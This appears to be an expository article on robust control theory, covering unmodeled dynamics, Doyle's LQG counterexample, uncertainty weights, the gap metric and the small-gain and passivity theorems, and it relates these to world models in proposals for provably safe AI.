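# Unmodeled dynamics and small-gain bounds in robust control, and their use for AI safety proofs

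## Feedback, models and what a model leaves out

Robust control is the branch of control engineering that deals with feedback systems whose mathematical models are incomplete. Its methods prove that a system stays stable as long as the real machine is within a stated distance of the model. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Editorial*, trace the field to 1975, when researchers at MIT began to ask why controllers that were optimal on paper did badly in realistic studies. Some AI safety researchers now want proofs about AI systems that would also rest on a model, in this case of the world in which the AI acts.

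### The vocabulary of a feedback loop

In a feedback system the output helps to determine the next input. Cruise control in a car is a familiar case. The car is the *plant*, the real system that somebody wants to control. It turns a throttle command u into a speed y, or in symbols y = Hu, where H stands for whatever the car really does with the command. The *controller* compares the speed with a desired speed r and sets the throttle. The simplest rule makes the command proportional to the error:

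u = K(r − y)

Nobody can write down H completely. Tyres flex, fuel burns in pulses, and the throttle valve takes time to move. The engineer works with a *nominal model*, a simplified description on which both the design and the proof rest. For the car it might be

ẏ = −ay + bu

where ẏ is the rate of change of speed, a the strength of drag and b the strength of the engine. A usable model, according to Theory of Computing Report's *Small World Models* (2026), must be rich enough to cover whatever may happen and small enough to compute a controller from. Those two demands pull against each other, and something always stays out.

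A loop is *stable* if deviations from its steady state die away on their own. Substituting the controller into the car's model gives ẏ = −(a + bK)y + bKr, so a deviation shrinks in proportion to e^(−(a+bK)t) whenever a + bK is positive. A microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker can form an unstable loop, in which the sound grows on each trip round until the amplifier reaches its maximum output.

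Much of the analysis works one frequency at a time. A stable linear system that receives a sine wave settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, with a different height and a shift in time. The *frequency response* H(jω) records both changes at each frequency ω (j is the square root of −1). The car's nominal model has the response

H₀(jω) = b/(a + jω)

whose size, b/√(a² + ω²), falls as ω rises. A slow press on the pedal changes the speed a good deal, while a rapid flutter of the foot hardly registers.

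A *norm* measures the size of a whole signal with a single number. The usual choice is

‖u‖ = √(∫ |u(t)|² dt)

and the heat that an electric current leaves in a resistor is proportional to the square of this number. The *gain* of a system is then the largest value that ‖y‖/‖u‖ can take over all inputs. An audio amplifier that multiplies bass by 8 and treble by 10 has a gain of 10. For a stable linear system the gain equals the peak of the frequency response, which engineers call the H-infinity norm; the car's nominal model has its peak at ω = 0, where the value is b/a. With several inputs and outputs the response at each frequency is a matrix, and the matrix's largest singular value (the most it can stretch any input) takes the place of the size.

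### Two kinds of ignorance

Suppose the car meets a hill. The slope adds a term w to the equation:

ẏ = −(a + bK)y + bKr + w

This is a *disturbance*, an outside signal that does not depend on what the car does. It leaves the factor in front of y alone, so deviations still decay at the old rate. If |w| never exceeds some W, the hill's effect on the speed eventually stays within W/(a + bK). A steeper hill means a larger error, but no hill can make the errors of a stable linear loop feed on themselves. (Nonlinear systems lack this protection: a strong enough gust can push an aircraft into a regime where its controller no longer works.)

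Now suppose instead that the road is flat and the model has a gap. The throttle valve and the engine each respond with a lag of τ seconds, and the engineer has left both out. These are *unmodeled dynamics*: behaviour of the plant that the model omits and that responds to the controller's own commands. The rates at which deviations grow or shrink are now the solutions s of

(s + a)(τs + 1)² + bK = 0

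and some of them describe growing oscillations as soon as bK exceeds 2(1 + aτ)²/τ. With a = 0.1 per second and lags of half a second, the limit is 4.41 per second. On the nominal model every positive K gives a stable loop, and a larger K is simply better because it shrinks the effect of hills. An engineer who trusted that model would keep raising K and drive the real car into oscillation.

Gentle driving would not reveal the two lags, because at low frequencies they multiply the response by almost exactly 1. They matter only when the command changes quickly. This pattern is common. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lectures on Dynamic Systems* describes nominal models as usually accurate at low frequencies and poor at high ones, where parasitic effects, nonlinearities and changes over time dominate. Engineers sometimes leave these effects out because measuring them didn't seem worth the effort, and sometimes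 because including them would complicate the design process, even though they are well understood.

The formal difference is small on paper. MIT's *Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026), a set of lecture notes, writes the true response as H = (1 + δ)H₀, where δ is the relative error at each frequency. The error has the same effect as an extra signal w = δu at the plant's input, the very place where a disturbance might enter. But this w is a multiple of the command u, so it closes a second loop through the part that the model omits. If the nominal loop is stable, and under mild technical conditions, the real one is stable too as long as

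1 + (1 + δ)K(jω)H₀(jω) ≠ 0

at every frequency and for every δ that the engineer wants to allow. Robust control later generalised δ to an "uncertainty block", an unknown system of bounded size.

The oldest measure of tolerance for such errors is the *gain margin*, the range of constant factors m by which the plant's response may differ from the model's before the loop goes unstable. The *phase margin* measures tolerance for unexpected shifts in timing. Each margin assumes that the model is wrong in only that one respect.

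### Doyle's counterexample

By the 1970s the dominant design method was optimal control. In its basic form, the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the engineer assigns weights to deviations and control effort, then computes the controller that minimizes the weighted total. The plant's state is the set of variables that, together with future inputs, determines its future behavior. If the controller can measure the whole state, LQR provides robustness as a by-product. Safonov and Fan credit P. K. Wong with proving in 1975 that such a loop tolerates a 50% loss of gain or any increase in gain, even when several input channels vary at once. A year later Safonov and Athans extended the result to phase shifts of up to 60 degrees.

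In practice, controllers rarely measure every state variable. MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) describes a magnetic levitation teaching experiment whose sensors measure two of three state variables, and a propeller arm whose sensors measure only one. The standard remedy is a Kalman filter, which runs the nominal model alongside the plant and corrects the model's state with each new measurement. The combination of LQR and a Kalman filter is called linear quadratic Gaussian control, or LQG. LQG treats everything the model leaves out as random noise of known strength, and it has the lowest average cost when that assumption holds.

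Does any of the LQR guarantee survive? Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, answered in an abstract of three words: "There are none." His plant has two states:

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

ẋ₂ = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

Here w is process noise of intensity σ and v is measurement noise of intensity 1. The cost to minimise is the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal controller applies u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), where the hats mark the filter's estimates, and the filter corrects both estimates by d(y − x̂₁). The two numbers have simple formulas:

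f = 2 + √(4 + q)  and  d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Now let the real plant respond to mu where the model has u. The filter still computes with m = 1, so each command leaves an error of (m − 1)u in its prediction, and the filter processes that error as though it were noise. The error comes back through the estimate into the next command. To see whether the loop survives, Doyle wrote out its characteristic polynomial, whose roots are the growth rates of the deviations. It has degree four, and stability requires all its coefficients to be positive. Only the last two contain m:

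d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

1 + (1 − m)df > 0

The first condition requires m to stay above 1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df), and the second requires it to stay below 1 + 1/(df). As q and σ grow, so do f and d, and both limits approach 1, which completes the proof. With q = σ = 1000, the product df is about 1135, and a 0.09% increase in the plant's gain is enough to destabilise the loop. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) discretises the same example, with the same weights, at ten steps a second. Its optimal controller keeps the loop stable only for gains between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times the nominal value.

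A large q makes the controller aggressive, and a large σ makes the filter rely heavily on its measurements. Doyle remarked that control folklore recommended both as ways to make a design less sensitive, but his result showed the opposite effect.

### How much weight the example can bear

The counterexample shows that LQG control has no guaranteed stability margin, but not how often an engineer who makes reasonable choices will meet such a case. That depends on how typical the example is, and one unusual feature is that a single noise signal enters both states. Since f and d are both larger than 4, df is always above 16, so every LQG design of this form, even one with mild choices of q and σ, becomes unstable before the gain has risen by 6.25%.

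If the noise enters only the second state, where the command also enters, designing the filter for stronger noise raises the upper limit on m. With q = 1, the limit is only 1.08 for a noise intensity of 1, but it rises to about 6 for an intensity of a million and to near 170 for 10¹². The plant and the cost stay the same. Engineers call this deliberate overstatement of the noise loop transfer recovery, and Doyle pointed towards it in his note when he suggested adding fictitious noise. A conventional three-term controller, K(s) = 10(s + 2.5)²/(s(0.01s + 1)), also does well, keeping Doyle's plant stable for every gain above roughly a third of the nominal one. So the plant is not especially hard to control. The trouble comes from optimising against one particular description of the noise without checking anything else.

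Recht (2026) is harsher in *At least it's an ethos?*, a post from his graduate seminar on feedback. He calls the LQR margins "a bit of a mathematical illusion" because they vanish once the controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements. This seems right about the guarantee, but it is too strong as a description of LQG designs in general, given how far a different noise assumption restores the margins.

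The problem also arose in more realistic designs. Safonov and Fan recount two studies from before Doyle's note. In one, an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. The other, on the F-8C Crusader aircraft, ended with a call for "common sense pragmatic techniques" to repair a design that pure theory had produced. Safonov and Fan blame inadequate attention to stability margins in both cases. They made that diagnosis in hindsight, and the submarine study was classified, but it suggests that competent teams ran into the difficulty without being told to look for it.

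*The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) points out that some plants lack robustness under any controller, including certain plants with unstable zeros (roughly, plants that first move the wrong way when pushed). *On the Lack of Robustness of Observers* (2023) shows that if a linear plant is unstable, arbitrarily small errors in its modeled dynamics can make a filter's estimation error grow without bound, whatever correction the filter applies. A controller that keeps the plant's state bounded can prevent this, but the estimate then depends on the loop staying stable, which is itself in doubt.

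Measuring the plant so well that the margin no longer matters can take a lot of data, especially in fragile cases. Lee and colleagues studied a discrete-time relative of Doyle's example in which a parameter σ sets both the measurement noise and the penalty on control effort, and the loop is fragile when σ is small. They prove that for any method that turns N recorded runs into a linear controller, the worst-case excess cost near the true plant is at least a constant times σ^(−3/2)/N once N is large. If σ is cut by a factor of 100, keeping this bound the same therefore takes 1000 times as many runs.

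Doyle advised testing the margins of each specific design, which requires someone to specify which model errors to test against. A proposal for AI safety has the same requirement. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems come with quantitative safety guarantees built from three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* states mathematically which of those effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a checkable guarantee that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. The paper calls for the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, with conservative over-approximation where feasible. But people, markets and other machines respond to what an AI does, so whatever the world model omits about them is closer to the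 car's missing lags than to a hill. Can a bound on the size of that omitted part support a safety proof, as it supports a stability proof in robust control, and what would have to be true of the world for the bound to hold?

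## Neglected dynamics as a block of bounded size

To quantify what a model omits, robust control engineers replace the single nominal model with a family of plants and look for a proof that covers every member. Each plant in the family is the nominal model connected to an unknown system Δ, about which they assume little beyond a limit on its gain. Lehtomaki (1981), in *Practical Robustness Measures in Multivariable Control System Analysis*, explains why someone has to state such a limit. A model is a reasonable approximation only for inputs within some range of amplitude and frequency, and because there is "no 'truth in modelling' law", that range is rarely supplied with the model.

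Writing s in place of jω in a frequency response gives the *transfer function*, which for the car is H₀(s) = b/(s + a). The plant's *poles* are the values of s that make the transfer function infinite, and the car has only one, at −a. Each pole is a rate at which some motion of the plant grows or decays on its own, so the plant is unstable if any pole has a positive real part.

### Additive and multiplicative error

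The simplest family adds the unknown to the model:

H = H₀ + Δ, with the gain of Δ at most c

At each frequency the nominal response is a point in the complex plane, and the family fills a disk of radius c around it. The drawback, as Lall (2001) points out in *LFTs and robustness*, is that the radius stays the same while the response shrinks as frequency rises. If c is 5% of the car's steady response b/a, the disk already allows a 100% error at ω = 20a, which is 2 radians per second for a = 0.1.

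The remedy is a *weight* W, a known function of frequency that is small where the model is good and large elsewhere:

H = H₀ + WΔ, with the gain of Δ at most 1

The disk now has radius |W(jω)|. The weight W includes everything the engineer claims to know about the size of the error, so the magnitude of Δ is bounded by 1 at every frequency.

The multiplicative form puts the weight on the relative error δ in H = (1 + δ)H₀ instead, by setting δ = WΔ:

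H = H₀(1 + WΔ)

This form suits parts in series with the plant, such as valves, amplifiers and sensors, because the relative error from leaving one out does not depend on the rest of the plant.

Take a neglected lag, whose true response is 1/(Ts + 1) where the model has 1. The relative error is −Ts/(Ts + 1), and its size is

Tω/√(1 + T²ω²)

If a model leaves out a first-order lag with time constant T, the relative error is roughly Tω at low frequencies, reaches 71% at ω = 1/T, and stays below 100% at all frequencies. A single neglected lag can weaken and delay a signal, but it can't reverse the signal's sign.

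A neglected delay of d seconds is worse. The true response contains a factor e^(−jωd), and the relative error has the size

|e^(−jωd) − 1| = 2|sin(ωd/2)|

The error from neglecting a delay d also begins as roughly ωd, but it reaches 100% at ω = π/(3d), about 1.05/d, and 200% at ω = π/d, where the delayed signal is exactly inverted. For a delay of 0.1 seconds, the error reaches 100% at 10.5 radians per second, or 1.7 cycles per second. Two equal lags in series, such as the car's throttle and engine lags, fall in between. Their combined error passes 100% at ω = 0.71/τ and peaks at 115%.

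Often the engineer knows only that the delay lies somewhere between 0 and d. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese derive the envelope for this case in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*. It equals 2 sin(ωd/2) up to ω = π/d and 2 at higher frequencies, where some delay in the range always gives the full 200% error. The weight W(s) = 2.2ds/(ds + 1) lies above that envelope everywhere. When engineers can't describe the omitted part this exactly, they have to base the envelope on measurements or judgement.

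### Pulling the unknown out of the loop

The next step separates the unknown from everything else. Take the multiplicative form, with the controller's reference set to zero because it doesn't affect stability. Call the signal that enters the block z and the signal that leaves it w:

z = Wu,  w = Δz,  y = H₀(u + w),  u = −Ky

Now disconnect Δ and ask how a signal w travels through the known part of the loop and back to z. Substituting gives u = −KH₀(u + w). With L = KH₀, the *loop gain* that a signal picks up on one trip round the nominal loop, the result is

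z = Mw, where M = −W · L/(1 + L)

The same steps with the additive form give M = −W · K/(1 + L). In both cases the feedback system becomes a loop of two blocks, a known M and an unknown Δ. Scherer shows in *Theory of Robust Control* that if the controller stabilises the nominal model, then M and all the other known paths are stable, and instability can arise only through the factor 1/(1 − MΔ). The small-gain theorem then gives a condition on the size of M that rules this out.

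Larger systems have several unknowns. Lall's example is a mass on a spring with a damper, mẍ + cẋ + kx = u, in which the mass m is known to within 10%, the damping c to within 20% and the stiffness k to within 30%. Moving the unknown parts to one side gives

mₙẍ = u − cₙẋ − kₙx − w₁ − w₂ − w₃

where the subscript n marks nominal values and the w's are unknown forces:

w₁ = δₘ(0.1mₙẍ),  w₂ = δ_c(0.2cₙẋ),  w₃ = δₖ(0.3kₙx)

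Each δ is a number between −1 and 1. The three forces depend on the acceleration, the velocity and the position, so they are not disturbances. Each unknown exchanges signals with the modeled part through its own pair of ports. Stacking the unknowns gives a single matrix Δ with the three δ's on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Scherer notes that the diagonal pattern appears whenever unknowns from different components go into one Δ. He counts the controller as one of these components, because the version that runs on a computer differs slightly from the one on paper. (The structured singular value makes use of the off-diagonal zeros.) The method works for any unknown that enters the equations through addition, multiplication and division. An unknown delay enters through an exponential, so the engineer has to cover it with a disk instead.

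### What the family contains and what it leaves out

Representing neglected dynamics as a block of bounded size admits more plants than necessary. Suppose that a plant's gain is a fixed number between 1 and 3. The multiplicative form centres this range on 2 and allows an error of 50%. But Δ may be any stable system with a gain of at most 1, so the family also contains plants that shift the phase by up to 30 degrees, and plants with thousands of state variables. Dahleh and colleagues attribute the excess to the missing phase information. The bound limits how far the real response may lie from the nominal one but not in which direction, so a proof has to hold for the most harmful direction at the frequency where the loop is weakest.

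The excess can be large. Scherer covers a satellite model with a lightly damped resonance at 1 radian per second and damping anywhere from about half to twice its nominal value. The uncertain damping causes a large relative error near the resonance and almost none elsewhere. At 10 radians per second the error is at most 0.4%, but his weight, 1.1s/(s + 0.5), allows 110%. A controller that fails for some member of this family may therefore still work on every satellite that could exist. Random sampling can also miss the members that cause instability. When Scherer shrank the weight to 0.8s/(s + 0.5), all the samples he simulated looked stable, but an exact calculation showed that some member of the family would destabilise the loop.

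Varying the physical parameters is not enough, according to Lehtomaki, because a model with uncertain parameters normally keeps a fixed number of state variables, while neglected dynamics add new ones. For example, no choice of a and b in b/(s + a) will reproduce a throttle lag. The unknown block can represent dynamics with extra state variables, although it also covers far too many other possibilities.

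Since Δ is stable, it cannot add an unstable pole to the plant. Dahleh and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes modeling careful enough to capture the unstable poles. Scherer's definition is a little looser. It compares sizes only along the frequency axis and requires the model and the plant to have the same number of unstable poles, so the real plant may be 1/(s − 2) where the model is 1/(s − 1). Under either definition, a plant with one more unstable pole than its model is outside the family, even if the difference looks small on a plot.

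The block also doesn't cover signals that travel through ports missing from the diagram. In the cruise control loop, a block at the throttle can represent anything the car does in response to the command, but not a driver who turns up the desired speed r whenever the car feels sluggish. That driver closes a second loop from y back to r, which the analysis leaves out because it assumes that r comes from outside and sets it to zero. Increasing W wouldn't fix this, because W only limits the strength of the unknown path from z to w.

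### Plants that look different but behave alike

Whether two plants are close also depends on the form of the block. Consider a water tank whose level is the accumulated inflow, with transfer function 1/s, and the same tank with a small leak, 1/(s + e). Their additive difference at frequency ω is

|1/(jω) − 1/(jω + e)| = e/(ω√(ω² + e²))

which is infinite at ω = 0 for every e above zero. If water runs in steadily, the sealed tank fills without limit while the leaky one levels off. The relative error is no help either, since it equals 100% at ω = 0 however small the leak. Yet with the controller K = 1, deviations decay as e^(−t) in the sealed tank and as e^(−(1+e)t) in the leaky one. No level controller would notice a leak of 1%.

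*Coprime-factor uncertainty* removes the difficulty by writing the plant as a fraction, H₀ = N/D, in which N and D are both stable and share no unstable zeros. The real plant is then

H = (N + Δ_N)/(D + Δ_D)

The sealed tank can be factored with N = 1/(s + 1) and D = s/(s + 1). The leaky tank has the same N, and its denominator is D + e/(s + 1), so Δ_N = 0 and Δ_D = e/(s + 1). Since Δ_D has gain e, a small leak is now a small error. The same holds for a negative e, although that makes the plant unstable. An unknown in the denominator can move poles across the stability boundary, which a stable Δ added to or multiplying the model cannot do.

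The *gap metric*, which George Zames and Ahmed El-Sakkary brought into control theory in 1979, turns this into a distance between plants. It compares the sets of input-output pairs (u, y) that the two plants allow. If a plant merely multiplies its input by p, its pairs form a line of slope p, and the gap between two such plants is the sine of the angle between their lines. Slopes of 100 and 1000 differ by 900, but the lines are only half a degree apart. A later variant by Glenn Vinnicombe, the ν-gap, works frequency by frequency:

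max over ω of |H₁ − H₂| / √((1 + |H₁|²)(1 + |H₂|²))

provided that the two plants pass a test on their counts of unstable poles. If they fail it, the ν-gap is 1, the largest possible value. For the two tanks it comes to e/√(1 + e²).

JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, a page from a control software library, compares 100/(s + 1) with a version that has two extra lags of 0.025 seconds. The two respond so similarly to a step input that it would be hard to tell them apart using noisy data, but they behave very differently in a feedback loop. The page also lists 100/(s − 1), which is unstable on its own. The table gives the largest error of each kind for these pairs and for the tanks.

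| Model | Real plant | Additive error | Relative error | ν-gap | Real loop with K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/(s + 1) | 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²) | 4.8 | 115% | 0.89 | unstable |
| 100/(s + 1) | 100/(s − 1) | 200 | 200% | 0.02 | almost as predicted |
| 1/s | 1/(s + 0.01) | infinite | 100% | 0.01 | almost as predicted |

The additive error ranks the pairs in exactly the wrong order. It is smallest for the one plant that the controller fails to stabilise.

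The theory guarantees that a controller stabilises every plant whose ν-gap from the model is less than the controller's stability margin. MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, describes a ν-gap near zero as meaning that any controller that stabilises one plant also stabilises the other, but this need not hold when the margin is very small. The 0.09% rise in gain that can destabilise Doyle's LQG loop moves the plant by a ν-gap of less than 0.0005. For the sealed tank with K = 1, the margin is 1/√2. A tank of the form 1/(s − e), which gains water faster the fuller it is, lies within this distance exactly when e is less than 1, which is also exactly when the loop is stable.

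But the gap is not the best distance for every purpose. Lanzon, Engelken and colleagues (2011), in *Robust stability and performance analysis for uncertain linear systems*, define the distance between two plants as the size of the smallest Δ that accounts for their difference in a given form, and as infinite if no such Δ exists. In their example of neglected actuator dynamics, the multiplicative form gave tighter guarantees than the ν-gap. That makes sense, since each form assumes where the model is wrong, and the multiplicative form places the error in series with the plant, where the actuator is.

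### Lowering the loop gain where the model is poor

Weights usually grow with frequency because the neglected parts have their own time scales. The errors from several lags and delays roughly add up while they are small. With lags of 10 and 20 milliseconds and a delay of 30 milliseconds, the model is off by about 6% at 1 radian per second and by more than half at 10. At some higher frequency the error passes 100%, and from there on the disk of possible responses includes zero and values of the opposite sign, so the designer no longer knows whether a control action will help or hurt.

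The formula for M shows what to do about it. The small-gain theorem asks for

|W| · |L/(1 + L)| < 1

at every frequency. At low frequencies, where feedback is strong, L is large and L/(1 + L) is close to 1, so the condition comes down to a model error below 100%. Where the error is larger, L has to be small. If |W| = 2, as for an unknown delay above π/d, a loop gain below 1/3 meets the condition whatever its phase, and one above 1 never does. Designers therefore make the loop gain fall off, or *roll off*, before the model becomes unreliable. The price is that feedback does little at those frequencies. It multiplies the effect of a disturbance by 1/(1 + L), so a loop gain of 1/3 removes a quarter of it at best.

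Dahleh and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a motor that turns a flexible beam. Their nominal model, H₀ = 6.28/s², treats the beam as rigid, and the controller K = 500(s + 10)/(s + 100) settles this model within a few tenths of a second. A fuller model adds a term for the beam's bending, 12.56/(s² + 0.707s + 28). The relative error from omitting this term peaks at about 1500% near 5.3 radians per second and levels off at 200% at higher frequencies. The small-gain condition fails from roughly 3 to 70 radians per second.

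They report that the fast controller destabilises the fuller model. With the plus sign they print in front of the bending term, this appears to be a slip. The loop's characteristic polynomial,

s⁵ + 100.7s⁴ + 9519s³ + 99,220s² + 110,120s + 879,200

has only decaying solutions, though one oscillation takes about eight seconds to shrink by a factor of e. With a minus sign, which is what one would expect when the motor is at one end of the beam and the sensor at the other, the loop does go unstable. The relative error has the same size either way, so the block covers both beams and any guarantee has to hold for the worse one.

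Their remedy keeps the rigid model and treats the bending as unmodeled dynamics. This keeps the controller simple, and further bending motions can go into the same block. The new controller, K = 0.0005(s + 0.01)/(s + 0.1), meets the condition by a wide margin. It is the old design slowed by a factor of exactly 1000, so the beam now takes minutes to settle. Much of that delay is unnecessary, since a version twenty times faster would still meet the condition. But even that version would be fifty times slower than the controller the rigid model seemed to allow.

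## The small-gain theorem

The condition that slowed the beam controller comes from a theorem about any two systems connected in a loop. Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, wanted to judge stability from broad features of each part, such as how much it amplifies its input, without assuming that the parts are linear or constant over time. His first result is that a loop gives bounded responses to bounded inputs if its open-loop gain is less than one. Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011), in *Input–Output Stability*, trace the subject to H. S. Black's feedback amplifier of 1927, and credit I. W. Sandberg and V. M. Popov with foundational work in the same years as Zames.

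### Statement and proof

Let each of two systems G₁ and G₂ receive the other's output plus a signal from outside:

e₁ = u₁ + G₂e₂

e₂ = u₂ + G₁e₁

A minus sign in the loop can go into G₂. Assume that both systems are stable, with finite gains g₁ and g₂, and that the loop is *well posed*, which means that every pair of outside signals determines the internal signals, and that these never depend on the future. If g₁g₂ < 1, the loop is stable. To prove it, use the fact that the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms:

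‖e₁‖ ≤ ‖u₁‖ + g₂‖e₂‖ ≤ ‖u₁‖ + g₂(‖u₂‖ + g₁‖e₁‖)

Collecting the terms in ‖e₁‖ gives

‖e₁‖ ≤ (‖u₁‖ + g₂‖u₂‖)/(1 − g₁g₂)

and swapping the indices gives the bound for e₂. There is one gap, since the subtraction makes sense only if ‖e₁‖ is finite, and that is part of what the proof has to show. The usual repair is to cut every signal off at some time T. The norms up to T are finite, and because the right-hand side doesn't grow with T beyond the limit above, the bound survives as T goes to infinity.

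The factor 1/(1 − g₁g₂) is the sum 1 + g₁g₂ + (g₁g₂)² + …, with one term for each trip round the loop. It equals 2 at a gain product of 0.5 and 100 at 0.99. A loop that barely passes the test is stable, but the theorem's bound on its response is very large.

Small gains do not guarantee well-posedness, which must be assumed separately. Suppose G₂ passes its input on unchanged, and G₁ returns zero when its input is smaller than 1 in size and −0.5 times its input otherwise. The gain product is 0.5, but with u₁ = 1.2 and u₂ = 0 the equations have no solution, because they give e₁ = 1.2 if |e₁| < 1 and e₁ = 0.8 if |e₁| ≥ 1.

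Since the theorem uses so little about the parts, it can handle neglected dynamics in a nonlinear plant. Teel and colleagues consider a controller designed as though the actuator delivered every command at once. The real actuator takes a time proportional to a small number ε. They treat the gap between the delivered and the commanded value as the output of a second system, driven by the rate at which the command changes. This system has gain εγ₂, where γ₂ depends only on the type of actuator. If the rest of the loop has gain γ₁ from that gap back to the (suitably scaled) rate of change, the whole is stable whenever

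ε < 1/(γ₁γ₂)

So a fast enough actuator does not destabilize the loop, and the theorem gives a sufficient speed. The argument requires the nominal loop to settle exponentially and its equations to have bounded slopes.

### Why the linear condition is also necessary

Dahleh and colleagues give a sharper statement for the linear loop of a known, stable M and an unknown Δ. The loop is stable for every stable Δ with gain at most 1 *if and only if* the H-infinity norm of M is less than 1.

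One direction repeats the earlier proof in terms of frequency. An unstable loop would need a growth rate s with a real part of zero or more, and a nonzero vector x that returns unchanged after one trip around the loop, x = M(s)Δ(s)x. A stable system's gain bound on the frequency axis also holds at all such s, by the maximum modulus principle of complex analysis. M(s)Δ(s)x is therefore always shorter than x, so no such s exists.

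For the other direction, suppose that at some frequency ω₀ the largest singular value σ of M is 1 or more. The singular value decomposition then supplies two vectors of length 1, an input direction q and an output direction p, with

M(jω₀)q = σp

Now choose the unknown block to undo this:

Δ(jω₀) = (1/σ)qp*

where p* is the conjugate transpose of p. This block turns p into q/σ, and M turns q/σ back into p. A sine wave of frequency ω₀ in the direction p therefore circulates for ever without decaying. If M sends its second input to its first output with a factor of 2 and does nothing else, for example, the destabilising block sends its own first input to its second output with a factor of ½.

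The remaining step is to find a real, stable system that has this response at ω₀ and no larger gain at any other frequency. Dahleh and colleagues build it from factors of the form (s − α)/(s + α). Each factor has gain 1 at every frequency, and varying α can give it any phase from 0° up to 180° at ω₀. With a plus or minus sign in front, these factors can match the phase of every entry of q and p*, so the finished block has gain 1/σ at all frequencies.

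The construction may need every entry of Δ, so it works when Δ is one full matrix. If Δ stands for several separate components, the family may not contain the destabilising block, and the structured singular value handles that case. A failed test shows only that some member of the family destabilises the loop, and that member may not be the actual plant.

### A neglected delay

Take the plant 1/(s + 1) with proportional gain K = 10, and suppose that the model omits a delay of d seconds. The loop gain is L = 10/(s + 1), so

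T = L/(1 + L) = 10/(s + 11)

*Robustness analysis for unstructured uncertainty*, a page of teaching notes, puts the small-gain condition in the form |T| < 1/|W| at every frequency. With the delay's relative error, 2|sin(ωd/2)|, as |W|, this becomes

20|sin(ωd/2)| < √(ω² + 121)

Above 16.7 radians per second, the right-hand side exceeds 20 and the condition holds for any delay d. Below that frequency, the condition limits d, most tightly at about 13.45 radians per second, so the test certifies every delay shorter than 0.1565 seconds.

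This loop is simple enough that we can also calculate the exact delay limit. The loop's gain falls to 1 at ω = √99, or 9.95 radians per second, where the plant already lags by 84.3°. The loop becomes unstable when the delay adds the remaining 95.7° needed to reach 180°, which happens at a delay of 0.1679 seconds. The limit from the small-gain test is 7% lower.

The loss arises because a delay only shifts a signal's phase, while a block of the same size can also amplify the signal. At 13.45 radians per second the loop gain is only 0.74, and a delay doesn't change it, so the real loop cannot sustain an oscillation at that frequency. However, some block in the family raises the gain to 1 with exactly the phase shift needed to sustain one.

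The simpler weight given earlier for an unknown delay, W(s) = 2.2ds/(ds + 1), lowers the largest certified delay much further, to 1/11 of a second, or 54% of the true limit. Most of that loss comes from rounding up the size of the error to get a convenient formula, not from the theorem.

Engineers still accept this sort of loss. *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (2026) analyzes filters that correct a controller's commands to keep a system within safe limits. A pure phase shift puts the response on an arc of the unit circle, which is awkward to compute with, so the paper encloses the arc in a disk and applies the gain test to the disk.

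### What the test loses by ignoring phase

The small-gain test can be conservative by much more than seven percent. Suppose two copies of the lag 3/(s + 1) are connected in negative feedback. Each has gain 3, so the gain product is 9, far above the test's limit of 1. The loop is still stable, because its growth rates solve (s + 1)² + 9 = 0, which gives s = −1 ± 3j, and every deviation decays as e^(−t). In positive feedback, the same two lags have a growth rate of s = 2, so the loop is unstable. The gains are the same in both cases, so a test based only on gains cannot accept one loop and reject the other.

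Zames's paper already contained a way to do this. Write ⟨u, y⟩ for the integral of u(t)y(t) over time. A system is *passive* if this integral is never negative, whatever the input and however long the time span. If u is a voltage and y a current, the integral is the energy that the system absorbs, so a passive circuit never gives out more energy than it has taken in. For the lag, multiplying its equation ẏ + y = 3e by y and integrating from rest gives the stronger property

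⟨e, y⟩ ≥ ‖y‖²/3

In negative feedback, e₁ = u₁ − y₂ and e₂ = u₂ + y₁. When the two energy integrals are added, the terms that contain both y₁ and y₂ cancel:

⟨e₁, y₁⟩ + ⟨e₂, y₂⟩ = ⟨u₁, y₁⟩ + ⟨u₂, y₂⟩

The left side is at least (‖y₁‖² + ‖y₂‖²)/3, and the right side is at most the combined size of the inputs times the combined size of the outputs. The combined size of the outputs is therefore at most 3 times that of the inputs. If any larger number k replaces the 3 in each lag, the same argument gives a bound of k. This is one case of the *passivity theorem*, which requires both systems to be passive and some of the inequalities to be strict.

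For a linear system with one input and one output, passivity means the phase stays within ±90°. Two such systems in series therefore cannot shift the phase by more than the 180° that turns negative feedback into positive. This explains why the fast controller left one version of the flexible beam stable even though it failed the small-gain test by a wide margin. When the bending term has a plus sign, the path from the motor's torque to the beam's angular velocity is passive, and the controller, rewritten to act on velocity, also keeps its phase within ±90°. With a minus sign, the error is the same size, but the path is no longer passive.

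Choosing a better centre for the unknown can also let us prove that the loop with two lags is stable. The frequency response of 3/(s + 1) runs along a circle with centre 1.5 and radius 1.5, so we can treat one lag as the constant 1.5 plus an unknown of gain 1.5. Absorbing the constant into the rest of the loop turns the other lag into 3/(s + 5.5), which has a gain of 0.55. The gain product is now 0.82, and the small-gain theorem applies. A failed test therefore sometimes means that the engineer chose a poor nominal model. Zames's theorem on *conic* systems, the second main result of his paper, generalizes this change of centre.

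### Phase with several inputs and outputs

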